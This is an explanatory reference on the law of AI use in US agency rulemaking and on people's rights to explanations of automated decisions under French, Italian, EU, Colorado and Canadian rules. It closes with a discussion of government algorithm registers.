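Officials must generally follow the same process to repeal a rule as to issue one, which typically takes a year, according to Government Executive (2025). DOGE's plan to delete rules with AI would not have avoided that process. But the Administrative Procedure Act exempts internal procedures, general policy statements and guidance on what existing law means from the process. An agency that uses a prompt to decide which claims look suspicious might argue that the prompt is exempt for one of these reasons.

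Courts have added detail to these duties. Ascher explains that they have long required agencies to disclose the "critical factual material" behind a proposal, including assumptions and data. In 1977, a federal appeals court refused to enforce a food safety rule on smoked fish because the Food and Drug Administration had not shown the public the studies it relied on and had not answered a comment that its heating requirement would make smoked whitefish unsellable.

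The usual test for whether a rule is "arbitrary and capricious" comes from *State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court case. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. It reasoned that carmakers would mostly fit belts that people could detach, so the requirement might save few lives. The Court ruled against it, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone.

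Under *State Farm*, a rule is arbitrary if the agency did any of the following:

- relied on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider
- entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem
- gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence
- gave an explanation too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

Ascher and Lewis write in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that language models are prone to these kinds of mistakes. Both work for Governing for Impact, the group that asked OPM about its use of AI. A model can invent a study, agree with a false assumption in its prompt, or miss evidence in a record too long for it to process. If a challenger finds such a mistake in the final rule, a court can strike the rule down without asking whether a person or a model made the mistake.

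### When software supplies part of the evidence

Agencies used computer models in rulemaking long before language models existed, and courts decided what agencies had to explain about their use. An agency must explain a model's assumptions and methods, show that it understands the model's limits, and fully defend any part that someone challenges. The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court that hears many challenges to regulations, gave the reason in a passage that Ascher and Lewis quote. It insisted that "ultimate responsibility for the policy decision remains with the agency rather than the computer".

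They would apply the same duty to language models. An agency would have to explain how it chose, developed and prompted the model, how it checked the answers, and why it considers them reliable.

How well this works depends on what the language model did. Suppose a federal agency proposes that gas pipeline operators inspect their valves every 18 months. The table gives a plausible reading of existing law for five ways AI might have helped, though no court has confirmed it:

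| What the language model did | Closest existing duty | What the agency would probably have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the grammar | None | Nothing |
| Read 5,000 accident reports and estimated that 12% of leaks began at a valve | Disclosing data and explaining computer models | The reports, the prompt and how staff checked the 12% |
| Suggested 18 months | Giving reasons and considering alternatives | Why 18 months is better than 12 or 24 |
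| Summarised the comments | Considering comments | How staff made sure that the summary was fair, if someone challenged it |
| Wrote the published reasons | Giving reasons | The reasons themselves; whether it must also name their author is disputed |

The duty to explain a computer model applies well to the 12% estimate. A pipeline engineer could read a sample of the reports, find that the language model had counted leaking pumps as valves, and say so in a comment. She couldn't do this if the agency published only the percentage.

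This duty is hard to meet for the 18-month suggestion. A conventional model of valve wear has equations, and a critic can challenge its assumptions one at a time, but nobody at the agency can list the assumptions that led a language model to suggest 18 months. Asking the model won't settle the matter because the reason it gives may not be the one that produced the answer, as The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) points out. The supplier may also know more about the model than the agency does. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, notes that the deregulation tool SweetREX runs mainly on Google's Gemini, so the government is unlikely to fully understand how the underlying model was trained.

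The agency could treat the suggestion simply as an idea. Officials also get ideas from lobbyists and newspapers, and the law requires them to defend an idea with their own evidence but not to defend its source. That seems the right approach to the 18 months, provided somebody at the agency gathers the evidence.

### Showing your work

Strandburg argues that explaining a rule improves it as well as informing the public. She answers the common defence of opaque AI, that human decision-makers are black boxes too, by saying that this is exactly why the law makes them give reasons.

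She compares writing reasons to the maths teacher's rule that pupils must show their work. Officials who have to explain a choice may notice gaps in their argument. They will be more careful if they know that hostile experts will read the explanation, and will find it harder to conceal a bias. The duty to explain also forces specialists to talk to each other. In the pipeline example, the lawyer explaining the 18 months would have to ask an engineer, who might tell her that most valves fail in their first winter.

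Strandburg wrote in 2019 about predictive models that supply criteria nobody can read. Her best example is a model that hospitals might have used to decide which pneumonia patients needed urgent care. Researchers trained a readable version on the same data and found that it treated people with asthma as low risk. Asthma patients are actually at high risk, but they had done well because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care. The more accurate, unreadable version presumably had the same fault, and its makers couldn't tell what other faults it had. Experts normally check rules for such blind spots before anyone gets hurt, but they can't do this when a rule is unreadable.

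She doesn't argue for banning such tools. If courts demanded a complete account of how an unreadable model turns facts into results, agencies could not use one in a regulation, and they might respond by pretending that their tools aren't rules. She thinks that would be worse than a ban, because the public would get no explanation even of the parts that people can explain.

Under her compromise, the agency would publish as part of the rule what the tool predicts, which facts it uses, which parts of the decision it automates, and how officials should combine its output with other information. The agency could not withhold these details as trade secrets. The supporting record would describe the training data and test results, but the agency would normally keep the data themselves confidential to protect people's privacy.

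When a language model drafts a regulation, the problem is almost the reverse. Any engineer can read "every 18 months" and think about the valves it would endanger. But the model can also write the explanation, and then, as with the heating grant record, the official may not notice that she has no reason of her own. The lawyer may also never call the engineer. Explaining a rule disciplines the people who make it only if they have to work out the explanation themselves, so Strandburg's argument applies even more strongly to AI-written reasons than to the models she had in mind.

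### How much people must do themselves

Ascher and Lewis consider an extreme case in which a model picks what to regulate, decides what to do, writes the justification and answers the public comments, while staff rubber-stamp the results. They argue that courts could plausibly read the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) to forbid this. One of their four grounds is the duty to explain a computer model.

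The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency adopt a rule only after considering public comments, and the Supreme Court expects the agency to examine the data and weigh the relevant factors. Ascher and Lewis doubt that an official given 12 minutes per rule, as DOGE proposed, has done either. They think a court might find the published reasons "contrived", the word the Supreme Court used in 2019 about the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census.

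Ascher and Lewis also look at how agencies read comments. The D.C. Circuit has warned that an agency may break the law if it relies on "severely skewed" staff summaries. A summary by Gemini can be too distorted to rely on, just as one by an overworked employee can. Ascher and Lewis concede that the limits of this doctrine are far from clear.

Their last argument is weaker. A court can disqualify an official whose mind is unalterably closed, although they know of no case where anyone has proved this. They suggest that a model may be unable to challenge its prompt or admit that a critic has a point. But the official who signs the rule can still change her mind, and she can tell the model to argue the other side. The doctrine would matter only if she had handed the whole decision to the model.

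Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional. They acknowledge that full rubber-stamping may prove unrealistic, since DOGE's former general counsel has written that agencies will still need human lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work. The EPA likewise says that people supervise its comment software throughout. Ascher and Lewis leave less extreme uses of AI for later, but most real disputes will probably be about those uses, such as a rule that an official edited for two days after a model drafted it.

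### Judging only the text

Jones and Ünel, of the Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University's law school, think existing law is adequate. In *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, they argue that the APA does not stop an agency from using software to gather evidence or even to recommend a policy. If the final rule is reasonable and fits the evidence, and the agency has answered the significant comments, a court will probably not ask how the agency used AI. If the agency ignored something important, the court will strike down the rule whether or not AI was involved. On this view, *State Farm* would have come out the same way if the agency had failed to consider airbags because it relied on a chatbot.

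They add that rulemaking already fell short of the APA's ideal of open deliberation. Agencies largely settle their rules before they invite comments, and interest groups comment mainly to preserve arguments for a later lawsuit. Agencies also had outside help with writing rules before AI. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Series on Contractors in Rulemaking* found that private contractors do many kinds of rulemaking work, sometimes extensively.

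That precedent is only partly reassuring. Dooling and Potter warned in *Regulatory Body Shops* that heavy use of contractors threatens the quality of an agency's reasoning and could itself violate the APA.

AI might also produce better rules. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Above the Law's *Trump Admin Plans To Let AI Write Transportation Regulations* (2026) argues that agencies now have more reason to write rules that spell out every contingency, and that experienced lawyers could use AI for the first drafts. The article is otherwise scathing about the Department of Transportation's plan. A contributor quoted in Notice & Comment's *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between* thinks federal agencies can learn from Virginia's success in modernising its regulations.

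Agencies may need software to keep up with public comments. Southern California's air pollution authority rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it, according to Skerry's *Don't Believe the Hype*.

Jones and Ünel think using AI can create legal risk for an agency. A judge who already doubts an agency's reasons may rule against it after learning that AI supplied them. They advise agencies to have a model propose several standards, with the advantages and disadvantages of each, and then choose among them. An agency that adopts the only standard a model offered, without further explanation, may have failed to consider alternatives.

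The two sides disagree about whether the APA governs the document an agency publishes or the thinking that went into it. Both can cite the statute and the cases, since judges test the published explanation but the agency must also have considered the comments. Jones and Ünel are probably right about what most courts will do, because the document is usually all a judge sees. But a prediction about enforcement doesn't show that an agency may lawfully adopt a rule that nobody there thought about.

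Judging only the text will also become less informative as models improve. A careful 200-page preamble used to be decent evidence that several people had spent months on a problem, but an agency can now get one in an afternoon. Another contributor to the symposium makes the related point that administrators have to forecast what a rule will do, and that writing plausible sentences doesn't replace this work.

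The European Union's treaties require its institutions to give reasons for the rules they make. Strandburg cites a 1992 comparison that found this duty roughly equivalent to the due process requirement in the US Constitution. The EU's courts can annul a measure that lacks adequate reasons, but for a general rule they accept a statement of the overall situation and the rule's aims. The EU has no general statute like the APA that requires its institutions to answer the major comments on a draft. An EU official who used AI to draft a rule could therefore satisfy the duty with a much shorter explanation than an American official would need, and the treaties don't require her to mention the AI.

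### Dooling's problem

All these arguments assume that somebody knows an agency used AI. Dooling's forthcoming paper, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), explains that people often don't know, because agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings and readers can't reliably recognise AI-written text. Anyone who wants to challenge a regulation for improper use of AI must first find out whether AI helped to write it.

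Courts also ordinarily trust what an agency says about the process it followed, the record it relied on and its reasons (Kranz 2025, *When Government Gets It Right*). Lawyers call this the presumption of regularity. In 1971 the Supreme Court added that when officials have recorded their reasons, a challenger must make a strong showing of bad faith before questioning them about how they decided. A challenger may therefore be unable to get the evidence needed to overcome the presumption without first overcoming it.

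The evidence about the Department of Transportation came from a leak. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* quotes the department's general counsel as saying, "We're flooding the zone." Anyone suing over a new transportation rule could cite this remark as a reason to look behind the published explanation. They would still have to connect it to their rule, and nobody outside the department knows which aviation rule AI drafted.

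Dooling thinks the secrecy about authorship might have been acceptable while courts could reasonably assume that agencies controlled the writing of their own rules. Contractors weakened that assumption and, in her view, AI undermines it completely. That may be too strong, since an official can keep control of a rule that a model wrote, as a minister can with a speech that an aide wrote. But outsiders can't tell which officials have kept control, and the assumption applies equally to all of them. Dooling accepts that AI can legitimately help with rulemaking, as long as people make the policy decisions.

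Dooling and Ascher report in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and the Administrative Procedure Act* that the Department of Veterans Affairs recently implied in a final rule that it had used AI, but declined to disclose how.

Judges have become more willing to doubt the government. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* collects examples, including one in which a court called a document a "contrivance" meant to avert a ruling. But several of these concern officials who evaded court orders. An agency with no such history, defending an ordinary regulation, can probably still expect a court to believe it.

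### Getting agencies to say so

An agency could simply disclose its use of AI in the regulation's preamble. In a memo for Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes AI at every stage of rulemaking, Skerry calls for a clear notice on any document that AI wrote in whole or in part. Jones and Ünel suggest a more detailed disclosure, in which the agency would name the model and its supplier, say at which stages it used AI, describe the inputs and how staff reviewed the outputs, and invite comments on those choices.

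A detailed disclosure is far more useful than a notice that AI was used. A notice on the pipeline rule wouldn't let anyone check the 12% figure, and once most officials use AI for something, the notice will appear on nearly everything. A voluntary system would also penalise agencies that are honest, since disclosing AI use reduces trust, as Schilke and Reimann found.

Members of the public can use their comments on a proposed rule to ask the agency to disclose any use of AI, as Governing for Impact did. Ascher argues that the agency probably has to give a reasoned response if the comment makes legal and policy arguments for disclosure. Asking takes little effort, and even a refusal can help someone who challenges the rule, because it shows a court that the agency had the chance to answer. If the agency denies using AI and a leak later shows that it did, a judge will have good reason to stop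 presuming that it is truthful. But someone has to ask about each rule, and the agency may reply that the law doesn't require an answer.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, which gives federal agencies non-binding advice on procedure, mildly favours openness. In a passage Ascher quotes, it says agencies "might prioritize transparency" to make their AI systems legitimate, help people review them, or coordinate their own work. According to Skerry, the Conference has also recommended best practices for using AI to review existing rules for outdated or redundant provisions, typing errors and wrong cross-references.

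Congress could require agencies to disclose when AI helped to write a regulation. A 2022 law already makes agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, but a department can list a drafting tool without identifying the regulations it was used to draft. The REAL Act, introduced by Democrat Bill Foster and Republican Pete Sessions, would make federal officials disclose AI-generated content in their publications. It had not advanced since its introduction as of February 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). The bill would solve Dooling's problem only if "publications" included proposed and final rules.

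Other bills would increase the use of AI. One was introduced on 22 January 2026, according to AIP's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Streamline the Code of Federal Regulations Act* (2026). It would have the White House budget office search existing regulations with an AI tool every year. FedScoop reports that the agency concerned would decide whether to act on the results. Skerry describes another bill, H.R. 67, which would add AI to the tools agencies can use to assess mass comments.

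A statutory duty is the only one of these remedies that would bind an agency determined not to disclose its use of AI. The duty should cover significant uses but not grammar correction. For each regulation, a named official could state whether AI estimated any facts, proposed the standard, summarised the comments or wrote the reasons, and how staff checked its work. The agency would also have to keep the prompts and outputs for as long as anyone can challenge the rule, so that a court could test the statement. The Department of Transportation would have to stop deleting them after seven days.

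## What explanation is owed to a person whom an automated decision affects?

France's constitutional court ruled in 2018 that a public authority may let an algorithm alone decide a person's case only if it can explain to that person, in detail, how the algorithm handled the case. Most other laws require less, generally entitling people to know that a machine took part in a decision, what counted against them and how to contest it. Very few entitle people to know why the rule counts those factors against them. Some of the newest duties are not yet in force.

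### Algorithms that revise their own rules

In May 2018 a group of French senators challenged a newly passed data protection law that allowed public authorities to decide individual cases by algorithm alone. They argued that a self-learning algorithm could change the rules it applied, so officials would no longer know which rules had settled a case. They also argued that an authority using such an algorithm would hand its rule-making power to software and couldn't publish its rules, because nobody could determine them in advance.

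The court upheld this part of the law because it found enough limits on what authorities could do. Its reasoning, in the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), went as follows:

1. An algorithm may apply only rules and criteria that the authority responsible for it has set in advance. The authority therefore keeps its power to make the rules.
2. The person affected has safeguards. The authority must tell her that it used an algorithm and, if she asks, describe the algorithm's main features. She can appeal, and the officials who hear her appeal may not rely on the algorithm alone. An algorithm may not decide by itself using sensitive data, such as her health or ethnic origin.
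3. The authority must control the algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to her in detail and in terms she can understand how it dealt with her case.

The court barred authorities from relying solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and validation, because no authority could then give that explanation.

Under the ruling, an authority also may not let an algorithm decide alone if disclosing how it works would reveal a protected secret, for example about state security.

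The French court's 2018 ruling bars algorithms that revise their own rules without official approval, but it doesn't bar every system whose decisions are hard to explain. A tax office that retrains its model every month complies if officials check and approve each new version. An authority can also avoid the bar by having an official make the final decision, even if she nearly always follows the algorithm. A language model that works from a fixed prompt doesn't revise its own rules, but an office that let it refuse claims would still have to explain each refusal in detail, and the model's own explanation might not reflect how it reached the decision. The court was not considering language models in 2018, so it is uncertain how French judges would apply the ruling to them.

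### Algorithms that people can know

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, set a broader requirement in 2019. Teachers had complained that software had posted them to schools far from home without regard to their preferences, and that they couldn't find out how it worked. In decision no. 2270, the court accepted that public authorities may use algorithms but required the algorithm to be "knowable" (*conoscibile*). People must be able to learn who made it and how, how it reaches a decision, what priorities it follows and which data it treats as relevant. Because the algorithm works as a legal rule, the authority must also explain it in words that citizens and judges can understand. In decision no. 8472, later that year, the court added that an algorithm should not be the only basis for a decision and must not discriminate.

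A teacher who is told the software's priorities learns about the rule as well as her own posting, so she can argue, for example, that the ministry should have put distance from home before seniority. Such an explanation works best for conventional software, whose designers chose its priorities. If a model learned its priorities from past data, there may be nobody who can state them.

### What the GDPR requires now

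The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Article 22 allows companies and public bodies to make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15 lets the person request information about how the machine reached the decision.

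In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender relies heavily on the score. A bank therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having a clerk sign the refusals.

The right to information is vaguely worded. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, notes that experts disagree about what "meaningful information about the logic involved" requires. The Court of Justice had answered much of that question on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. In that case, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had automatically rated her a poor risk.

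The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data to reach her result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand them. The agency might meet the duty by telling her how far different data would have changed the result.

Douglas doubts that anyone can reliably explain a complex model. Common methods such as LIME and Shapley values estimate how much each fact contributed to a result, but only approximate what the model did. He would therefore allow fully automated decisions only when the model is simple enough for people to follow.

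That may go too far, because a lender can rerun an application with one fact changed and truthfully report the new result, even if it can't explain how the model works as a whole. This is close to what the court suggested. However, the applicant learns only about the facts the lender chose to change, so Douglas is right that she would learn more from a simple model.

### What the AI Act will add

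The EU's AI Act classes software that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Four of its articles deal with the records and controls for high-risk systems:

- Article 11 makes the developer write technical documentation before selling the system and keep it up to date.
- Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically.
- Article 13 makes the developer tell the organisations that use the system how accurate it is, where it is weak and how to interpret its output.
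- Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand, override and stop the system.

These articles serve regulators and the organisations that use the system, and a refused applicant can't use them to demand the technical documentation. But Article 86 entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, and the organisation that made the decision must provide them. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions in which a person took part.

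An amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the four articles, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. People probably can't count on Article 86 before December 2027 either, because it covers only high-risk systems and the EU has postponed the rules on those. A lawyer could argue that it already applies, because it is in a different chapter from the four articles. Until December 2027, the GDPR is the main source of a right to explanation in the EU.

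### Colorado's notices and reviews

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) describes the new law as decidedly narrower. It covers businesses whose automated tools materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits.

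Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a business must:

- tell people that it uses such a tool before it does so, for which a prominent public notice is enough
- describe in plain language, within 30 days of a refusal or other adverse outcome, what it decided and what part the tool played
- tell them how to find out more, including the tool's name and developer and the types and sources of personal data it used
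- let them correct factual errors in the data, though not opinions, predictions or scores
- offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable"
- keep records that demonstrate its compliance for at least three years after the decision.

A business still has these duties when someone checks the tool's output, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out. If a hiring manager mostly interviews the applicants whom software ranked highest, the ranking may well be covered. California's rules start on the same day but apply only where a business uses a tool's output without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). California defines human involvement strictly, so a manager who signs whatever the software recommends wouldn't count.

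Colorado also requires the reviewer to be able to overturn the decision, look at the original evidence and not default to the tool's answer. The state's Department of Law adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. A business must consider the harm to the person, the cost, the technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff when it judges whether a review is commercially reasonable. If it declines to hold a review, it must support that choice with specific evidence, according to the National Law Review (2026).

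The statute's list doesn't expressly include the reasons for a refusal. The August draft of the rules, in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would have required a business to state its principal reasons specifically. The business could not have simply cited its "internal standards or policies", but it could have cited an applicant's credit score and length of employment. If it had relied on a score or an inference about the applicant, it would have had to say so and identify the underlying data.

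Under Colorado's August draft rules, a business that couldn't accurately explain the principal reasons for a decision would not have complied, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026). That would have brought private companies close to the French position that an authority may not rely on what it can't explain. The department revised the draft in October after receiving more than sixty comments, so the August wording is a guide to its aims but not to what a business must now do.

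Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, filed a practical comment on the draft. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable* (2026), she argues that an invitation to appeal is not enough, because people must be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong. The draft's example is weak by that standard. An applicant who reads "length of employment" can't tell whether the lender has the wrong starting date for her job or wants someone who has been in a job longer.

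The law also leaves out the kind of benefits office discussed throughout this reference. It lists public benefits among its subjects, but the department thinks it doesn't apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). The law separately excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. A lodger would therefore probably get nothing from the law if a state office's model marked their claim as suspicious.

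### Whether Colorado can enforce it

xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued over the 2024 law on 9 April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Mondaq (2026) lists xAI's constitutional claims, which include that the law was too vague and that it compelled speech. The second claim matters here because a duty to explain is a duty to say something. On 27 April the court suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI and the state's attorney general.

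The suspension of enforcement now applies to the replacement law. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, or until 17 December, to ask the court to block the new law. Under the court's order, the attorney general can't enforce it until 14 days after the judge rules on that request, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The firm notes that xAI might not file a request. As of early December 2026, the law is due to take effect on 1 January, but a business that ignores it may face no penalty for some time.

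Enforcement could be light even after that. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the law, and until about 2030 he must generally give a business 60 days to fix a violation first. His department has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise isn't binding, and asks for a delay of at least twelve months. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer and children's groups asked for stronger rules.

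### Canada's sliding scale

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the government's Treasury Board issued in 2019, applies to federal departments but not to private companies. Before a department uses an automated system for decisions about people, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire that places the system on one of four impact levels, ranging from small, easily reversed effects to severe, permanent ones.

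The more serious the decision, the more the department must explain. For decisions at the lowest level, a website that explains common results in general terms can be enough. For more serious ones, the department must explain a refusal to the person affected, including the system's role, the criteria and the main factors in their case. At the top two levels, a human must make the final decision.

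This scale is sensible, because writing a detailed letter about every trivial decision would take staff time away from serious ones. But the department itself answers the questionnaire, so it has some incentive to choose answers that produce a lower level. The directive is also an internal government policy, which is harder for a citizen to enforce than a statute.

### One refused loan

The following case is invented. Nora applies to a bank for a loan to buy a van. A credit agency's software gives her a score out of 100, and the bank refuses almost everyone below 60. She starts with 75 points and loses some for an unpaid phone bill, for having been in her job for less than a year, and for moving house twice in two years:

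75 − 9 (phone bill) − 8 (job) − 4 (moves) = 54

The phone bill belongs to another woman with a similar name. Without it, Nora would have scored 63 and got the loan.

The French, Italian and Canadian rules above apply to public bodies, so for those countries suppose that she applied to a public loan programme that used the same formula. For France, suppose also that no official took part in the decision.

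| Regime | What Nora would learn | What she could do next |
|---|---|---|
| France | That an algorithm decided, and on request how it dealt with her file | Appeal to officials who can't rely on the algorithm alone |
| Italy | How the formula works, who made it and what priorities it follows | Challenge the formula or the refusal in an administrative court |
| GDPR | On request, how the agency used her data to reach 54, perhaps including that she would have scored 63 without the bill | Correct the bill, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result |
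| AI Act, Article 86, once it applies | What role the score played and the main elements of the bank's decision | Use the explanation under other laws, since the article creates no appeal |
| Colorado | Within 30 days, what the bank decided, what part the score played and how to request more information | Correct the bill and request a human review |
| Canada | The criteria and the main factors in her refusal, and the published impact assessment | Use the programme's own appeal process |

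In Colorado she would also benefit from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law that already requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. SB 26-189 lets a lender combine the two notices if the combined notice satisfies both laws.

Nora most needs to learn that the agency has put somebody else's phone bill on her record. A letter that gives her score and "payment history" as the reason wouldn't tell her that. It might even reassure her, since in experiments nearly empty explanations have raised people's trust. The letter could say "an unpaid phone bill from March" without taking more space, and she would spot the mistake at once.

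Colorado's bar on correcting scores could also hurt her. She can have the bill removed from her data, but the law doesn't expressly require the agency to calculate a new score. She would have to request a human review or apply again. A good reviewer would add back the nine points, but the bank can decline the review if it has evidence that a review isn't commercially reasonable.

The GDPR, at least as the Court of Justice interprets it, gives an applicant the most useful explanation of a private bank's refusal, but she has to ask for it. Colorado's notice comes without a request, so it will probably reach many more people, including those who have never heard of the law.

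### Trade secrets

Companies object that explanations reveal formulas they spent years developing. This is a real risk for a formula as simple as the one that scored Nora. If a score adds or subtracts points for 30 facts, a competitor could in principle work out the whole formula from the scores and data of about 31 suitably different applicants, one for each fact and one for the starting number. Working out a complex model would require data on far more applicants.

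But Nora needs only the three deductions in her own case, which reveal little about how the agency scores everyone else. The disputes are mostly about people who want more, such as a check that the agency applied its formula correctly.

In C-203/22, the Court of Justice required a company that claims a trade secret to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the affected person's. It also held that national law can't impose a blanket ban on disclosing trade secrets in these cases. Italy's Council of State was stricter with companies that supply public authorities. It reasoned that a firm that supplies software for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that comes with it.

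Colorado lets a business withhold trade secrets if it tells the consumer that it has done so. The consumer then knows that something is missing but can't have an independent person examine it unless the attorney general gets involved. The European approach seems better because a judge can test a claim of secrecy without making the secret public. Houston's teachers could have used such a procedure to check their scores.

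### Gaming the criteria

Another worry is that people who know the criteria will manipulate them. The worry is justified when people can change the recorded fact without changing what it is supposed to measure. If Nora stays in her job for another five months to avoid losing eight points, the bank gets what it wanted, which is a borrower with steady work. If she gives her parents' address to hide her moves, she gains four points but is no more likely to repay. To prevent this, the bank can check addresses or choose a fact that is harder to fake.

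The worry is more serious for fraud. If a benefits office announced that it investigated every claim above $900, it would soon receive many claims for $899. It could keep the threshold secret, or it could publish the threshold and also check a random 5% of smaller claims, so that a false claim for $899 might still be investigated.

Publishing selection criteria only after decisions are made can stop applicants from adapting their applications to them. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) concerns a French students' union that wanted universities to disclose the algorithms they used to sort applicants. The court let universities keep some of the process confidential but required them to publish their criteria once the admissions round was over. The next year's applicants could still adapt their applications if the criteria stayed the same.

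Colorado's law excuses businesses from disclosures that would compromise fraud-prevention programmes the law requires. Some exemption is reasonable, but people wrongly suspected of fraud have a particularly strong need for an explanation. The lodger knows he is under suspicion once an investigator has asked about his rent. Telling him why the office picked him would reveal much less at the end of the investigation than at the start. He could then point out that lodging in someone's house was the only unusual thing he had done.

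### The rule behind the refusal

Nora's explanation could be accurate and still leave her without knowing why moving house twice should take four points off her score. She might have moved to be nearer to work, which wouldn't make her a worse borrower. Deputies in France's Assemblée nationale raised a similar concern when they proposed an amendment to give citizens control over public algorithms themselves. They wanted to prevent discriminatory bias, which someone who sees only her own result can't detect.

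Defenders of individual explanations can reply that people may pool them. Suppose 200 refused applicants send their letters to a journalist, and 120 lost points for moving. She now knows that the rule exists and affects many people, which she might never have learned otherwise. The patients in Arkansas found out about their state's new formula in a similar way.

But the journalist can't judge the rule from those letters, because they don't show how many people who had moved twice got their loans or how many of them repaid. The bank has those figures. If it compared otherwise similar borrowers and found that 6.0% of those who had moved twice defaulted, compared with 5.9% of the others, the four-point deduction would be very hard to justify.

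Some of the regimes make organisations examine the rule. A Canadian department has to assess its system before using it, and Italy's requirement extends to the formula's priorities. The AI Act's technical documentation will give regulators some of the same information. In Colorado, by contrast, the replacement statute dropped the 2024 law's impact assessments, mandatory risk-management programmes and duty of reasonable care, according to Davis Polk. A Colorado lender will have to tell Nora what part the score played in her refusal, but the new law doesn't require an impact assessment that might show whether the deduction for moving is fair.

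## Do public registers and independent audits work?

Public registers help outsiders learn that a government uses an AI system, but they have large gaps, and few entries contain enough detail to check a rule. An audit can uncover faults that nobody would find in a register. Its value depends on what the auditor can see and whether anyone has to act on the findings.

### What governments list

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions or interacts with the public. The scheme began in 2021, but departments published few records until the government made it compulsory. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous twelve months. *Designing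 transparency for government AI* put the total at 125 by about April 2026, and Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* found 136 in August, from 73 public bodies.

The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* calls the departments' records "a full picture" of algorithms in central government services, which is too strong. The departments promised to publish records only for the tools they had identified by March 2025, so they could leave out a tool they had overlooked, or one they bought that April, without breaking the promise. The promise also excluded arm's-length bodies, the many public organisations that departments sponsor but don't run directly. The Government Digital Service says that in March 2026 it evaluated the records' effect on public trust, but its progress page gives no results.

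The Dutch register is larger. On 5 June 2026 it held 1,450 descriptions, up from 1,034 eleven months earlier, and 513 organisations had joined, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). The dashboard also lists municipalities that haven't joined, such as Aalsmeer, and those that have joined but published nothing, such as Alkmaar, so residents can at least ask their council why.

To know how many systems are missing from a register, someone has to count the systems as well as the entries. The Dutch tax administration had identified 84 algorithms with a significant impact on people and published 35 entries, according to a 2025 letter to parliament in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the official gazette. The gap is smaller than it looks, because some entries cover several algorithms and some algorithms may never go into use. Dutch customs had published all 48 of its own. Members of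 parliament have put forward several motions about how slowly the register is filling up, according to a later letter in the gazette.

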